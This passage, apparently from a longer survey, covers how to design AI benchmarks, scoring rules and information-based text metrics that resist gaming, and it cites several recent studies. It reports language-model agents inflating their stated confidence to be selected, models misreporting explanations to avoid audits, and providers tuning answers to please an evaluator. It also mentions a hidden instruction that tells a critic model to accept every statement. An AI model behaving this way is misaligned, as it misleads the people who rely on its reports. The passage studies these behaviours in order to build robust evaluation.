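A designer who can't measure everything might still get submitters to prepare for everything by keeping the test secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI developers who train models to do well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The designer knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others, often because it has built its own private tests.

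If a test is published and fixed, a developer who cares only about the score has no reason to improve abilities the test doesn't measure. Suppose society values four abilities equally, the designer can test two of them, and the developer has one unit of training effort to spend. Each ability equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the designer publishes the test, the developer splits the effort between the two tested abilities, and the average across all four is 0.35. If the test is secret and the developer thinks any of the four might come up, it trains all four equally, and the average is 0.50.

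Truong and colleagues prove that no published fixed test that omits part of what matters gives the best result in every situation. Their proof adds an untested task important enough to outweigh all the tested ones. A published test could still work well when untested abilities improve along with the tested ones.

Their alternative is to draw one task at random from the designer's collection and use the result as the score. A developer who doesn't know the collection then maximizes its average result over the tasks it expects. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

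4B × TV.

B is the largest possible difference between two AI models' results on one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from society's needs. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If society weights three tasks at 40%, 30% and 30% and the developer expects 50%, 30% and 20%, TV is 0.1. With results between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.4. A tighter version of the argument replaces the factor of 4 with 2, which lowers the limit to 0.2. Even the tighter bound gives no information once TV reaches 0.5, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

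The benefit comes more from secrecy than from randomness. A developer who cares about its average score would prepare the same way if the designer used the whole secret collection instead of a random sample, and the score would be less noisy. Drawing only a few tasks becomes useful when the designer repeats the test, because each round reveals the tasks it uses.

### Leakage and noise

Suppose the designer draws k tasks in each round and the developer sees them afterwards. In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer starts with expectations that match society's needs and updates them after each round. After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks and, if F tasks matter in total, gives them a weight of kt/(kt + F) in its expectations. As this weight grows, the developer trains more for the tasks the designer happens to test.

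Using fewer tasks slows this down but makes the score noisier. If results vary across tasks with a variance of σ², and the designer has n tasks in all, the variance of the average score is

(σ²/k) × (n − k)/(n − 1).

The table assumes that 400 tasks matter, that the designer has 90 of them, and that σ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration.

| Tasks per round | Typical error in the score | Weight on past tests after 20 rounds |
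|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 90 | 0 | 82% |

The noise matters less for comparing two AI models on the same tasks, because both benefit from an easy draw.

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind stops developers from memorizing answers. The benchmark LiveBench updates its tasks monthly for this reason. But the developer still learns which kinds of task come up. Truong and colleagues show that the designer also has to change the mix by adding tasks for neglected abilities. User complaints and audits can reveal these abilities. If the designer does this quickly enough, what the developer learned from earlier rounds goes out of date, and the loss shrinks again. In practice this can be slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

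Truong and colleagues simulated the trade-off with data from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions. They then built a pool of 400 tasks. The designer knew 90 of these, which covered only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks never improved the developer's result beyond the limit set by the four known skills. A secret test came close to the best possible result if the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on. Over 200 rounds, the accumulated loss ranged from less than 0.09 to more than 7.8. It was highest when the designer revealed many tasks per round and rarely corrected the mix. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way.

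The paper also derives a formula for the best number of tasks per round. When the designer corrected 1% of the mix each round, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. With 10% corrected, the formula gave about 12 and the best number was 34, though many values did almost as well. The formula is only a rough guide. The simulation takes the structure of skills from real data but assumes how the developer behaves, so it can't show whether real companies would respond to a secret test by training more broadly.

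### Random weights and risk aversion

Uncertainty about the weights can also help when submitters know every quality that might count. Ederer and colleagues give the example of law school rankings by *U.S. News*, which published its exact weights. Some schools cut full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates to improve employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would reveal less about its method.

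In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and only the worker knows which is easier. The designer wants similar effort on both. Published pay rates can't achieve this for both kinds of worker, even if the designer offers a choice of contracts, because a rate that makes the harder task attractive to one kind of worker overpays the other kind, who finds that task easier. The designer can instead announce that a coin flip after the work is done will decide which task pays more. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of each task to protect against an unlucky flip.

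Suppose the harder task takes 1.2 times as much effort, and the coin determines which task pays 1 per unit while the other pays nothing. A worker who is indifferent to risk puts 0.50 units into the easier task and none into the harder one. A worker with a risk aversion of 1 puts 0.31 units into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one, and a worker with a risk aversion of 4 puts in 0.23 and 0.19.

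The designer has to pay the worker more to accept the risk of random weights. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better than random weights if the designer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the designer's wish for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for one task. Random weights do best when the worker is very risk-averse and only slightly prefers one task.

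This limits their use with AI models. Standard reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average reward, so random weights have about the same effect as publishing their average. A company that fears one embarrassing public result, or an author with a single paper to submit, may be risk-averse. In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer is indifferent to risk, and the secret test works only because the developer doesn't know its contents.

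### Random decisions

A designer can also keep the criteria public and make the decision partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified and have a score of 2. The others are unqualified and have a score of 1, but can raise it to 2 at a cost equal to half the value of being accepted. If the designer accepts only those with a 2, everyone gets a 2, and half of the decisions are wrong. The designer can't raise the pass mark because 2 is the highest possible score.

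Suppose the designer instead accepts everyone with a 2 and half of those with a 1. Raising the score now adds only 0.5 to the chance of acceptance, which does not outweigh the effort, so nobody does it. The designer classifies all the qualified applicants and half of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Braverman and Garg prove that when the designer counts both accuracy and the effort that qualified applicants waste, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to game. This holds for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort gaming takes.

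The designer must commit to such a rule, because once nobody games, a score of 1 reliably identifies an unqualified applicant, and the designer would prefer to reject every applicant with that score. Braverman and Garg show that any random rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule has this problem. Ederer and colleagues' coin flip is more robust, since the outcome stays the same even if the designer chooses the odds while the worker is working.

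Random acceptance also treats identical applicants differently, which may be illegal. It works less well when applicants can try several times. An applicant with a 50% chance at each of three conferences has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one.

Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the score instead, so that a fixed pass mark still leaves the applicant unsure of the result. The designer never sees the exact score, so it isn't tempted to break a promise. In some of their examples, the noise makes decisions more accurate overall. It can also make them fairer. When two groups are equally qualified but differ in how easily they can game the score, the best single pass mark suits the larger group, and the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether gaming is easier or harder for it. Enough noise stops both groups from gaming and makes decisions equally accurate for both.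 A conference could add noise by choosing at random which of several AI graders reads each paper, but luck would then matter more, and Sano and Tsuruoka found that this weakens competition in auctions.

### What secrecy hides

A secret test improves coverage only if the developer's expectations about the test resemble society's needs. A company that expects every test to cover mathematics and programming will train for those even if the designer plans to test other things, and secrecy won't make it work on problems it has never heard of.

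Secrecy is also worse than publishing when the designer knows more than the developers about which abilities matter. This happens in a variant of the four-ability example where society gives a weight of 10% to each of the first two abilities and 40% to each of the last two. The designer has tests for the last two, but the developer expects tests of only the first two. If the designer publishes the test, the developer trains the last two abilities and the weighted average is 0.57, compared with 0.14 if the test stays secret.

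Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. An author whose paper gets a low score from a secret rule can't tell whether the grader made a mistake. Braverman and Garg add that secret rules tend to leak, which would help the best-connected submitters.

School examiners avoid some of these problems by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. Students know what the examiners value, but they can't safely skip a topic. A designer using an AI grader could similarly publish the list of qualities and their weights but keep the test tasks private. The test still wouldn't measure qualities missing from the list, so the designer has to look for them and add them.

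## Rules that reward honest claims about one's own work

Submitters often know things about their work that a grader can't measure. An author may know that an experiment worked only on the fifth attempt. A designer can ask for this knowledge, for example by having authors state the probability that another team will reproduce their main result, and then reward them based on how that probability compares with the outcome. Honesty is the best choice if the author cares only about this reward, but it may not be if the stated probability also affects whether the paper is accepted.

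### Proper scoring rules

A payment for forecasts is a proper scoring rule if people maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report pays less. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the theory back to work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. The best-known example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting by Glenn Brier. One version pays

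S = 1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. Misreporting therefore raises the forecaster's expected penalty by the square of the difference between r and p.

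Suppose an author believes that a result has a 60% chance of replicating and receives a payment of 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the result replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average. Reporting 0.9 earns 0.99 if the result replicates and 0.19 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.67, so overstating the probability by 0.3 lowers the average payment by 0.3², or 0.09. A payment of 1 − |r − y| isn't proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Reporting 0.6 then earns 0.52 on average and reporting 1 earns 0.60, so anyone who thinks replication is more likely than not earns the most by claiming to be certain.

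The designer has to reward every forecaster for accuracy, not just the best one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that a single prize for the best score encourages extreme reports. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the only rival reports 70%. By the forecaster's own estimate, an honest report has a 40% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen, while a report of 100% wins if the event happens and so has a 60% chance. The paper also describes a truthful contest that almost always picks the best forecaster when there are enough events, provided that learning about one event doesn't change forecasters' beliefs about the others.

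### When confidence decides who wins

Designers usually want to act on stated confidence as well as pay for it. When several language models work on the same task, a coordinating program may use only the answers from the most confident ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show why this breaks a proper scoring rule. Let selection be worth b to a submitter, and let the accuracy payment be η times the Brier score. A submitter whose honest report falls short of the cutoff by d can exaggerate by d and get in. This gains b and costs ηd², so it pays whenever

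b > ηd².

With a cutoff of 0.7, the author who believes 0.6 loses only 0.01η by exaggerating, so even an accuracy payment worth up to 50 times as much as selection would not keep this author honest. A larger η narrows the range of beliefs for which exaggeration is worthwhile, but submitters close enough to the cutoff can always gain from it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with six language-model agents that competed to supply search results for 200 queries. The system used the two most confident agents for each query. Each agent first committed to its results and an initial confidence, then stated its confidence again under different payment schemes.

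| Payment | Average rise in stated confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| Prize for selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Prize for selection plus Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier payment removed about two thirds of the rise, but half of the agents still crossed the cutoff. A larger accuracy payment might have worked better. Being selected was worth 1 in these experiments, and exaggeration could reduce the expected Brier payment by at most 1, so nearly any exaggeration that won a place was profitable. The agents were more honest than their incentives implied. When they could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of each report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same scheme.

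Exaggeration can also make confidence reports less informative. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent that benefited when users delegated tasks to it inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. On real tasks, this incentive made its reports less useful for judging what it could do.

### Taking back the prize

The simplest remedy, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Craig Boutilier, is to deduct the value of selection from the payment. If selection is worth 1, the system takes 1 from each agent it selects. Then only the Brier score depends on the report, so agents again do best by reporting honestly.

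Zhou and colleagues propose an audited pivot payment, in which a selected agent receives the value of its place if an audit finds its answer correct. The agent also pays a pivot charge equal to the value the other agents lose because it took part. The charge works like the price in a second-score auction.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the answer is correct. An agent believes its answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and its rival reports 0.70. If the system only deducts the prize, exaggerating to 0.71 lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.012. The pivot payment would add a loss of 0.10, because the agent would pay 0.70 for a place it expects to be worth 0.60. An honest report makes the system choose the best selection by the agent's own estimate, so no other report can improve on it. The Brier score is still necessary because many reports would produce the same selection.

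To keep costs down, the system audits a random subset of agents, regardless of what they reported or whether it selected them. It divides the outcome-based payments by the probability of an audit, which leaves the average payment unchanged.

The next table shows how agents behaved when they had the payoff tool.

| Payment | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
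|---|---|---|---|
| Prize plus Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Prize deducted, Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot payment | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Deducting the prize accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the simpler scheme reproduced the honest selection more often. But the pivot payment did better in simulations where agents misjudged their payoffs. With random errors of about 0.05, its selection differed from the one honest reports would produce in 11.2% of cases, against 18.6% for the simpler scheme. The simpler scheme matched it when the accuracy payment was about eight times as large. Because the agents in the table could look up their payoffs, the results don't show how honest they would be without that help.

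Both schemes depend on knowing what selection is worth. When the deduction was wrong by 5%, the share of queries with the honest selection fell from 100% to 46.5% under the pivot payment and to about 15% under the simpler scheme, even with agents that calculated perfectly. A conference probably doesn't know what an accepted paper is worth to an author's career, and couldn't deduct that value even if it did. Rare audits also make payments erratic. With a 10% chance of an audit, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing.

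### Raising the cutoff

A designer who can't take back the prize can set a higher cutoff to allow for exaggeration, as with Perez-Richet and Skreta's pass mark for inflated scores. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives an example in which the designer wants to approve everyone with at least a 40% chance of success. Approval is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier score, so submitters will exaggerate their chances by up to 0.3. A cutoff of 0.7 then approves everyone whose true chance is at least 40%, and no one else.

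However, everyone with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so the designer can't rank them. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule can make the right decision for everyone and also keep every report honest. The approval probability must rise steeply, but it doesn't have to jump at the cutoff. In the example, it could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7.

Like the pass mark, the cutoff lets the wrong people through if some submitters will exaggerate more than others. Here, they would do so because they value approval more. If approval were worth more than 0.36 to everyone, no cutoff would work, because some people with less than a 40% chance would gain even by claiming certainty.

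### Checks that depend on the claim

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that spending a limited checking budget on the boldest claims can undermine a proper scoring rule, though it may seem efficient. They asked language models how much each part of a question influenced the model's answer. In a hiring question, for example, the parts might include a candidate's race and years of experience. A checker then replaced one part several times, measured how often the answer changed, and penalized the model by the squared difference between that rate and its report.

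Suppose a model reports how often replacing a part changes the answer, and the true rate for one part is 0.5. If the checker tries three replacements, an honest report gets an average penalty of 0.083 from chance alone. But if the checker tests only the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid the test and the penalty by reporting 0. In a simulation where parts reported as more important got more checks, an agent that maximized its payoff reported 63.1% of the parts honestly and set the rest to zero. Adding a bonus for each checked part made the agent exaggerate the importance of irrelevant parts to attract checks.

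Spreading 10% of the checks evenly over all parts, whatever the model reported, raised honest reporting to about 98%. Five real language models followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the payoff of each report, but responded much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. A rule that works or fails in theory may therefore not do so with today's models, though submitters that calculate better will follow the theory more closely.

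### Bidding on an AI evaluator's verdict

A later check may be wrong, especially if an AI system carries it out. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction designed for this case. A buyer wants one of several language models to answer a query, and a correct answer is worth V. Each provider reports its model's cost and the probability that the buyer's evaluator will accept the model's answer. The bid's score is V times this probability, minus the cost.

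The provider with the highest positive score answers the query. If H is the runner-up's score, or zero if no rival has a positive score, the winner receives

V × verdict − H,

where the verdict is 1 if the evaluator accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A rejected winner therefore owes the buyer H. As in other second-score auctions, the payment doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

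In the following example, V is 10 and both providers have a cost of 2.

| Provider | Chance the answer is correct | Chance the evaluator accepts it | Score it bids | True value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 6 | 5 |
| B | 85% | 70% | 5 | 6.5 |

A wins and expects a payment of 8 − 5 = 3, which leaves a profit of 1. B's answers are better, but if B bid their true value of 6.5, it would win and expect a payment of only 7 − 6 = 1, less than its cost. Bidders forecast the verdict because it determines their pay. The evaluator's errors reduce the total gain from 6.5 to 5 and the buyer's share from 5 to 4.

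Chen and colleagues prove that a provider does best by bidding the score it expects, whatever the others bid, and that by its own estimate it never loses on average by taking part. The proof assumes that learning a rival's score would not change a provider's estimate of its own chances with the evaluator. This assumption can fail when all the providers find a query hard. In that case, a provider gains at most V times the change in its estimated chance of acceptance by misreporting.

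The paper also gives an upper limit on the loss from errors by the evaluator and the providers, but the limit is loose. In the simulated market, V is 20, the providers' ability levels run from 1 to 4.5, and the best provider offers a surplus of 5.25. With an evaluator error of only 0.5 on the ability scale, the limit allows a loss of 5.

On six sets of test questions, the auction gave slightly better quality for the money than the best of five existing methods for choosing a model. Its average quality was 0.805 against 0.775 on programming tasks and 0.785 against 0.783 on general knowledge. It also lost the least value when an AI judge supplied part of the verdict. However, the researchers trained the programs that supplied the bids, and these didn't try to game the auction, so the experiments don't test whether real companies would bid honestly.

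A provider in this auction can bid honestly and still game the evaluator. If a change in style raises A's chance of acceptance from 80% to 90% without improving its answers, A's honest bid rises from 6 to 7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that providers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user. Sano and Tsuruoka's second-score auction has the same weakness when errors depend on the bid.

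### Scoring written claims

Much of what submitters know is easier to put into words than into probabilities. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Wu and Hartline's method for applying proper scoring to text. Its data come from two algorithms courses in which students reviewed each other's homework, and it treats the instructor's review of the same homework as the correct answer. The method could also score an author's own list of a paper's weaknesses against a later expert audit.

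A language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then records whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. A numerical rule scores the student's review by comparing these entries with the instructor's. The table shows the scores under one such rule for a mistake that occurs in 20% of homework submissions.

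| Student's review | Instructor finds the mistake | Instructor finds no mistake | Average if the student hasn't looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says there is a mistake | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says there is no mistake | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't looked for the mistake gains nothing by guessing, while one who finds it can score 1. Finding a rarer mistake earns a higher score, so a student can't gain by repeating what is usually true. Persuasive wording affects the score only if it changes how the language model records a statement in the review. Wu and Hartline proved that the rule is truthful if the model misreads each statement in a student's review less than half the time. Even if it misreads more often, a student who knows nothing can't expect to score higher than by saying "I don't know". Both results assume that the model reads the instructor's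 reviews correctly.

This simple rule's scores had a correlation of only 0.294 with the marks that instructors gave the students' reviews. Lu and colleagues therefore adjusted the possible scores for each point to fit those marks as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper, which raised the correlation to 0.717. A language model that graded the reviews directly reached only 0.554, and students might be able to raise its scores by inventing comments. The fitted rule gave more weight to correctness than to clear presentation. Overfitting is a risk because there were only about 23 reviews per assignment on average and up to six scores to fit for each point.

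The method needs a trusted review of every submission it scores. It also treats that review as correct, so a student who finds a real mistake that the instructor missed gets no credit for it and may lose points.

### Who settles the outcome

All of these rules assume that submitters can't influence the outcome that determines their reward. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) examines what happens when they can. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, but reporting 60% persuades the evaluator to accept it 60% of the time. An honest report earns an average Brier score of 0.75, where higher is better, while the exaggerated one earns 0.76 because it makes acceptance more likely.

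Della Penna measures this influence by ε, the largest change in the verdict's probabilities that can arise compared with a reference verdict the submitter can't influence. If payments vary by at most L, influence can reduce the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Honesty therefore remains the best choice if

m > D + 2Lε,

where m is the smallest loss from lying under the reference verdict and D is the most a lie can gain the submitter through the decision itself, such as a prize for selection. With a Brier score that varies by 1 and no prize, an exaggeration of 0.3 costs 0.09, so the guarantee holds for that lie only if ε is below 4.5 percentage points.

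Raising the accuracy payment increases m and L in the same proportion. A large enough payment can therefore outweigh an outside prize for any given lie, but it can't make up for an evaluator that submitters can sway, because it also increases the reward for swaying the verdict.

An AI grader that reads the claim it has to check risks being influenced by it. Della Penna points out that using separate model calls for the decision and the evaluation doesn't help if the evaluator still sees the submitter's report or a summary based on it. A conference that asks authors for a probability of replication should hide that number from whoever judges the replication. It would be better still to base the verdict on hidden tests, records of what a program did, or reports by other people. If the designer lacks the resources to use these every time, they can use them for a random share of cases. Using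 them for half of the cases halves the submitter's influence on the verdict.

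## Scoring a text by the information it shares with a reference

Proper scoring rules need an outcome that someone eventually checks, and often there isn't one. No later event settles whether a peer review was thorough or a summary covered the main points. But the designer may have another, independent text on the same task, such as a second reviewer's report on the same paper. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses that text as a reference in place of the truth and rewards a submission for the information it gives about the reference.

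### Why agreement is the wrong thing to reward

Suppose half of all papers have a serious flaw, and two reviewers each independently reach the right verdict 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of papers (0.8² + 0.2²). If the designer rewards them for agreeing, they do better by reading nothing and always writing "sound", because they then agree every time.

Mutual information closes off this option. It measures how much knowing one text tells about another. One version, based on total variation distance, is

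I(X; Y) = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

P(x, y) is the probability that reports x and y occur on the same task, and P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if the reports were unrelated. The sum runs over all pairs of x and y. The better-known Shannon version averages the logarithm of P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) instead. Both measures are zero when the reports are unrelated.

The two honest reviewers both write "flawed" on 34% of papers and both write "sound" on another 34%. They disagree on the rest, with each reviewer writing "flawed" alone on 16%. If their verdicts were unrelated, each of these four combinations would occur on 25% of papers. Each differs from that by 9 percentage points, so the differences add up to 0.36, and the mutual information is half that sum, or 0.18. A reviewer who always writes "sound" has zero mutual information with any other reviewer.

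In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proposed paying each person the mutual information between their report and a random peer's. They proved that honesty is then the best choice whatever the others do, and that a person who makes no effort earns nothing on average. They also warned that a designer can only estimate this payment, for example from many similar tasks, because it depends on how likely every combination of reports is.

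The ideal payment has one loophole, consistent relabelling. If a reviewer always swaps "sound" and "flawed", the information shared with the other reviewer is still 0.18. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that if the designer knows nothing about people's prior beliefs, no truthful rule can always pay strictly more for honest reports than for such relabelling.

### Why rewording can't raise the ideal score

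Suppose a submitter turns a text X into a new text X′ by rephrasing it, padding it or changing its tone, without learning anything more about the reference Y. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

To see why, let M(x′|x) be the probability that the submitter turns x into x′. Because this doesn't depend on the reference,

P(x′, y) − P(x′)P(y) = Σ M(x′|x) × [P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)],

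where the sum runs over all original texts x. The differences for the new text are therefore mixtures of the differences for the old one. Mixing can make positive and negative differences cancel, but it can't increase their total size, because the probabilities M(x′|x) add up to 1 for each x. If one of the reviewers reports only half of the flaws they see, for example, the mutual information falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

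Submitters can still raise the score by learning more about the task. A reviewer who also reads the appendix may find a problem that the reference mentions, and the designer wants to reward that.

### From the formula to a metric

Nobody can list the probability of every possible review, but the total variation version can be defined in another way that makes it easier to estimate. Suppose someone sees pairs of texts and has to accept the matched pairs, meaning those about the same task. The mutual information is the largest possible gap between the shares of matched and mismatched pairs they accept. With the two reviewers, the best test is to accept a pair when the verdicts agree. This accepts 68% of matched pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, so the gap is again 0.18.

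*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a language model for this, called a critic, which reads two whole texts and judges whether they come from the same source. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares texts one statement at a time. A language model splits the submission's own reference, and references from other tasks, into single statements, and the critic judges whether the submission supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements in the submission's own reference minus the share in the unrelated references.

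In the following example, both references contain five statements, including praise for clear writing and an important topic.

| Review | Supported in its own reference | Supported in an unrelated reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes a missing control experiment and a gap in a proof | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 |
| Adds praise for the writing and the topic | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| Adds instead that a comparison uses an outdated method | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 |

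Generic praise cancels out because it fits other papers equally well. A hidden instruction telling the critic to accept every statement would cancel for the same reason. The cancellation holds only on average, since a particular unrelated reference may contain no praise, so Xu and colleagues averaged over four unrelated references. Praise that reviewers give only to good papers carries information, so it still earns points.

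### How much gaming can gain

A real critic makes mistakes, so its scores only approximate the mutual information. Suppose the average score is never off by more than ε, for gamed and ungamed texts alike. Then

score after gaming ≤ information after gaming + ε
≤ information before gaming + ε
≤ score before gaming + 2ε.

The middle step is the data-processing inequality, and the other two use the limit on the error. If ε is 0.05, gaming can add at most 0.10 to the average score. Xu and colleagues point out that the condition is hard to meet, because a critic that is accurate on ordinary texts may fail on texts unlike any it has seen.

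The guarantee is stronger for the metric in the table. Mutual information is the largest gap that any critic could achieve, so a flawed critic can only understate it on average. The critic's errors on gamed texts therefore can't help the submitter, and gaming can add at most the critic's error on ungamed texts. For example, if honest reviews have 0.5 mutual information with their references but the critic estimates only 0.4, gaming can add at most 0.1, by making real points easier for the critic to recognize.

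An older metric called GEM, from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), lacks this ceiling. It measures how much the submission raises the probability that a language model assigns to the reference. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the result can overstate the shared information as well as understate it.

### Tests on seven datasets

Xu and colleagues compared these metrics with ordinary AI graders that read the reference and then rate the submission directly. They used three datasets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. One of the peer-review datasets contained 300 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

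They first made the texts worse in up to six ways:

- replacing the text with one about a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
- rewriting the text from weak context, such as a paper's abstract or a news article's opening
- compressing it drastically, for example to a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict

A metric failed a degradation test if its average score didn't fall significantly.

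They also manipulated the texts without adding content. A language model rephrased them or made their opinions more positive, negative, hedged or extreme. Another manipulation added filler sentences. A metric failed a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly. The correlations in the table are simple averages over the four datasets with numerical human ratings.

| Grader | Correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
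|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, statement by statement | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| Critic, whole text | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Ordinary grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Ordinary grader, GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Ordinary grader, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| Ordinary grader, GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |

Both critics were also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference comes from the question and the scoring. When Haiku rated texts directly, manipulation raised its scores in 20 of the 30 tests.

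The zeros in the last column mean little without the degradation results, because a metric that returned random numbers would also pass nearly every manipulation test. The whole-text critic has some of this problem. On the ICLR reviews, its score barely changed when a review's verdict was reversed, because the review was still clearly about the same paper, which is an example of the relabelling loophole. The statement-level critic detected the reversed verdicts in all three review datasets.

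In its three failures, the statement-level critic didn't score texts written from weak context significantly lower than the originals. The ordinary graders often preferred such texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals on one summary dataset, and 0.69 and 1.18 higher on the two question datasets. Some of these answers may have been better, because a capable model can answer many questions from memory. But where they weren't, using this grader rewards submitters for working from weak context.

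Rephrasing the ICLR reviews raised Sonnet's scores by 0.25 standard deviations and GEM's by 0.07, but lowered the statement-level score by 0.14. Xu and colleagues suspect that GEM's score rose because their prompt let the model reorganize each review, which can make the review easier to match with the reference.

### The price of resistance

The ordinary graders agreed better with people on average. Whether a designer should give up this advantage depends on how much submitters will game the grader, and how unevenly. Suppose half of the submitters use a manipulation that raises their scores by d standard deviations, and good and bad submitters are equally likely to use it. The grader's correlation with quality is then divided by about √(1 + d²/4).

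On one of the two peer-grading datasets, making reviews more positive raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.74 standard deviations. This would lower the scores' correlation with human ratings from 0.53 to about 0.40, below the statement-level metric's 0.47. On the other dataset, the same manipulation raised scores by 1.09 standard deviations and would lower the correlation from 0.49 to 0.43, still more than twice the metric's 0.20.

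The ordinary grader is therefore the better choice when nobody has a reason to game it, and sometimes even when many people do. But the calculation leaves out two effects that favour the metric: weak submitters may game more than strong ones, and an ordinary grader that rewards superficial work will receive more of it over time.

### The same model with a different question

Robertson and Koyejo tested the whole-text critic on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 30 versions of each text under different instructions. The good-faith versions were accurate, though some were in an unusual style. The rest distorted the content or were written with as little effort as possible. GPT-4o-mini then served both as the critic and as an ordinary grader that picked the better of two texts.

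The critic scored the good-faith versions higher in all ten datasets, by 1.8 to 7.2 standard deviations. The ordinary grader found a clear difference (at least half a standard deviation) in only four datasets when it couldn't see the source, and in three it scored the bad versions higher. With the source, it found a clear difference in nine.

These figures average over many comparisons, which makes separation look easier than it is for a single text. Robertson and Koyejo so also measured how often a pair of accurate texts scored higher than a pair with one accurate and one bad text. Guessing would give 50%. The critic reached 70% to 77% in nine datasets but only 54% on peer reviews. It averaged 73%, compared with 66% for the ordinary grader, even though only the grader had the source.

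Robertson and Koyejo then made surface changes to summaries of Reddit stories, such as changing the case of letters or inserting repeated markers. The critic's success rate fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%, while the ordinary grader's ranged from 54% to 67%. The changes inflated the critic's raw scores by 0.03 to 0.11, but the scores stayed informative.

### Shared information is not the same as truth

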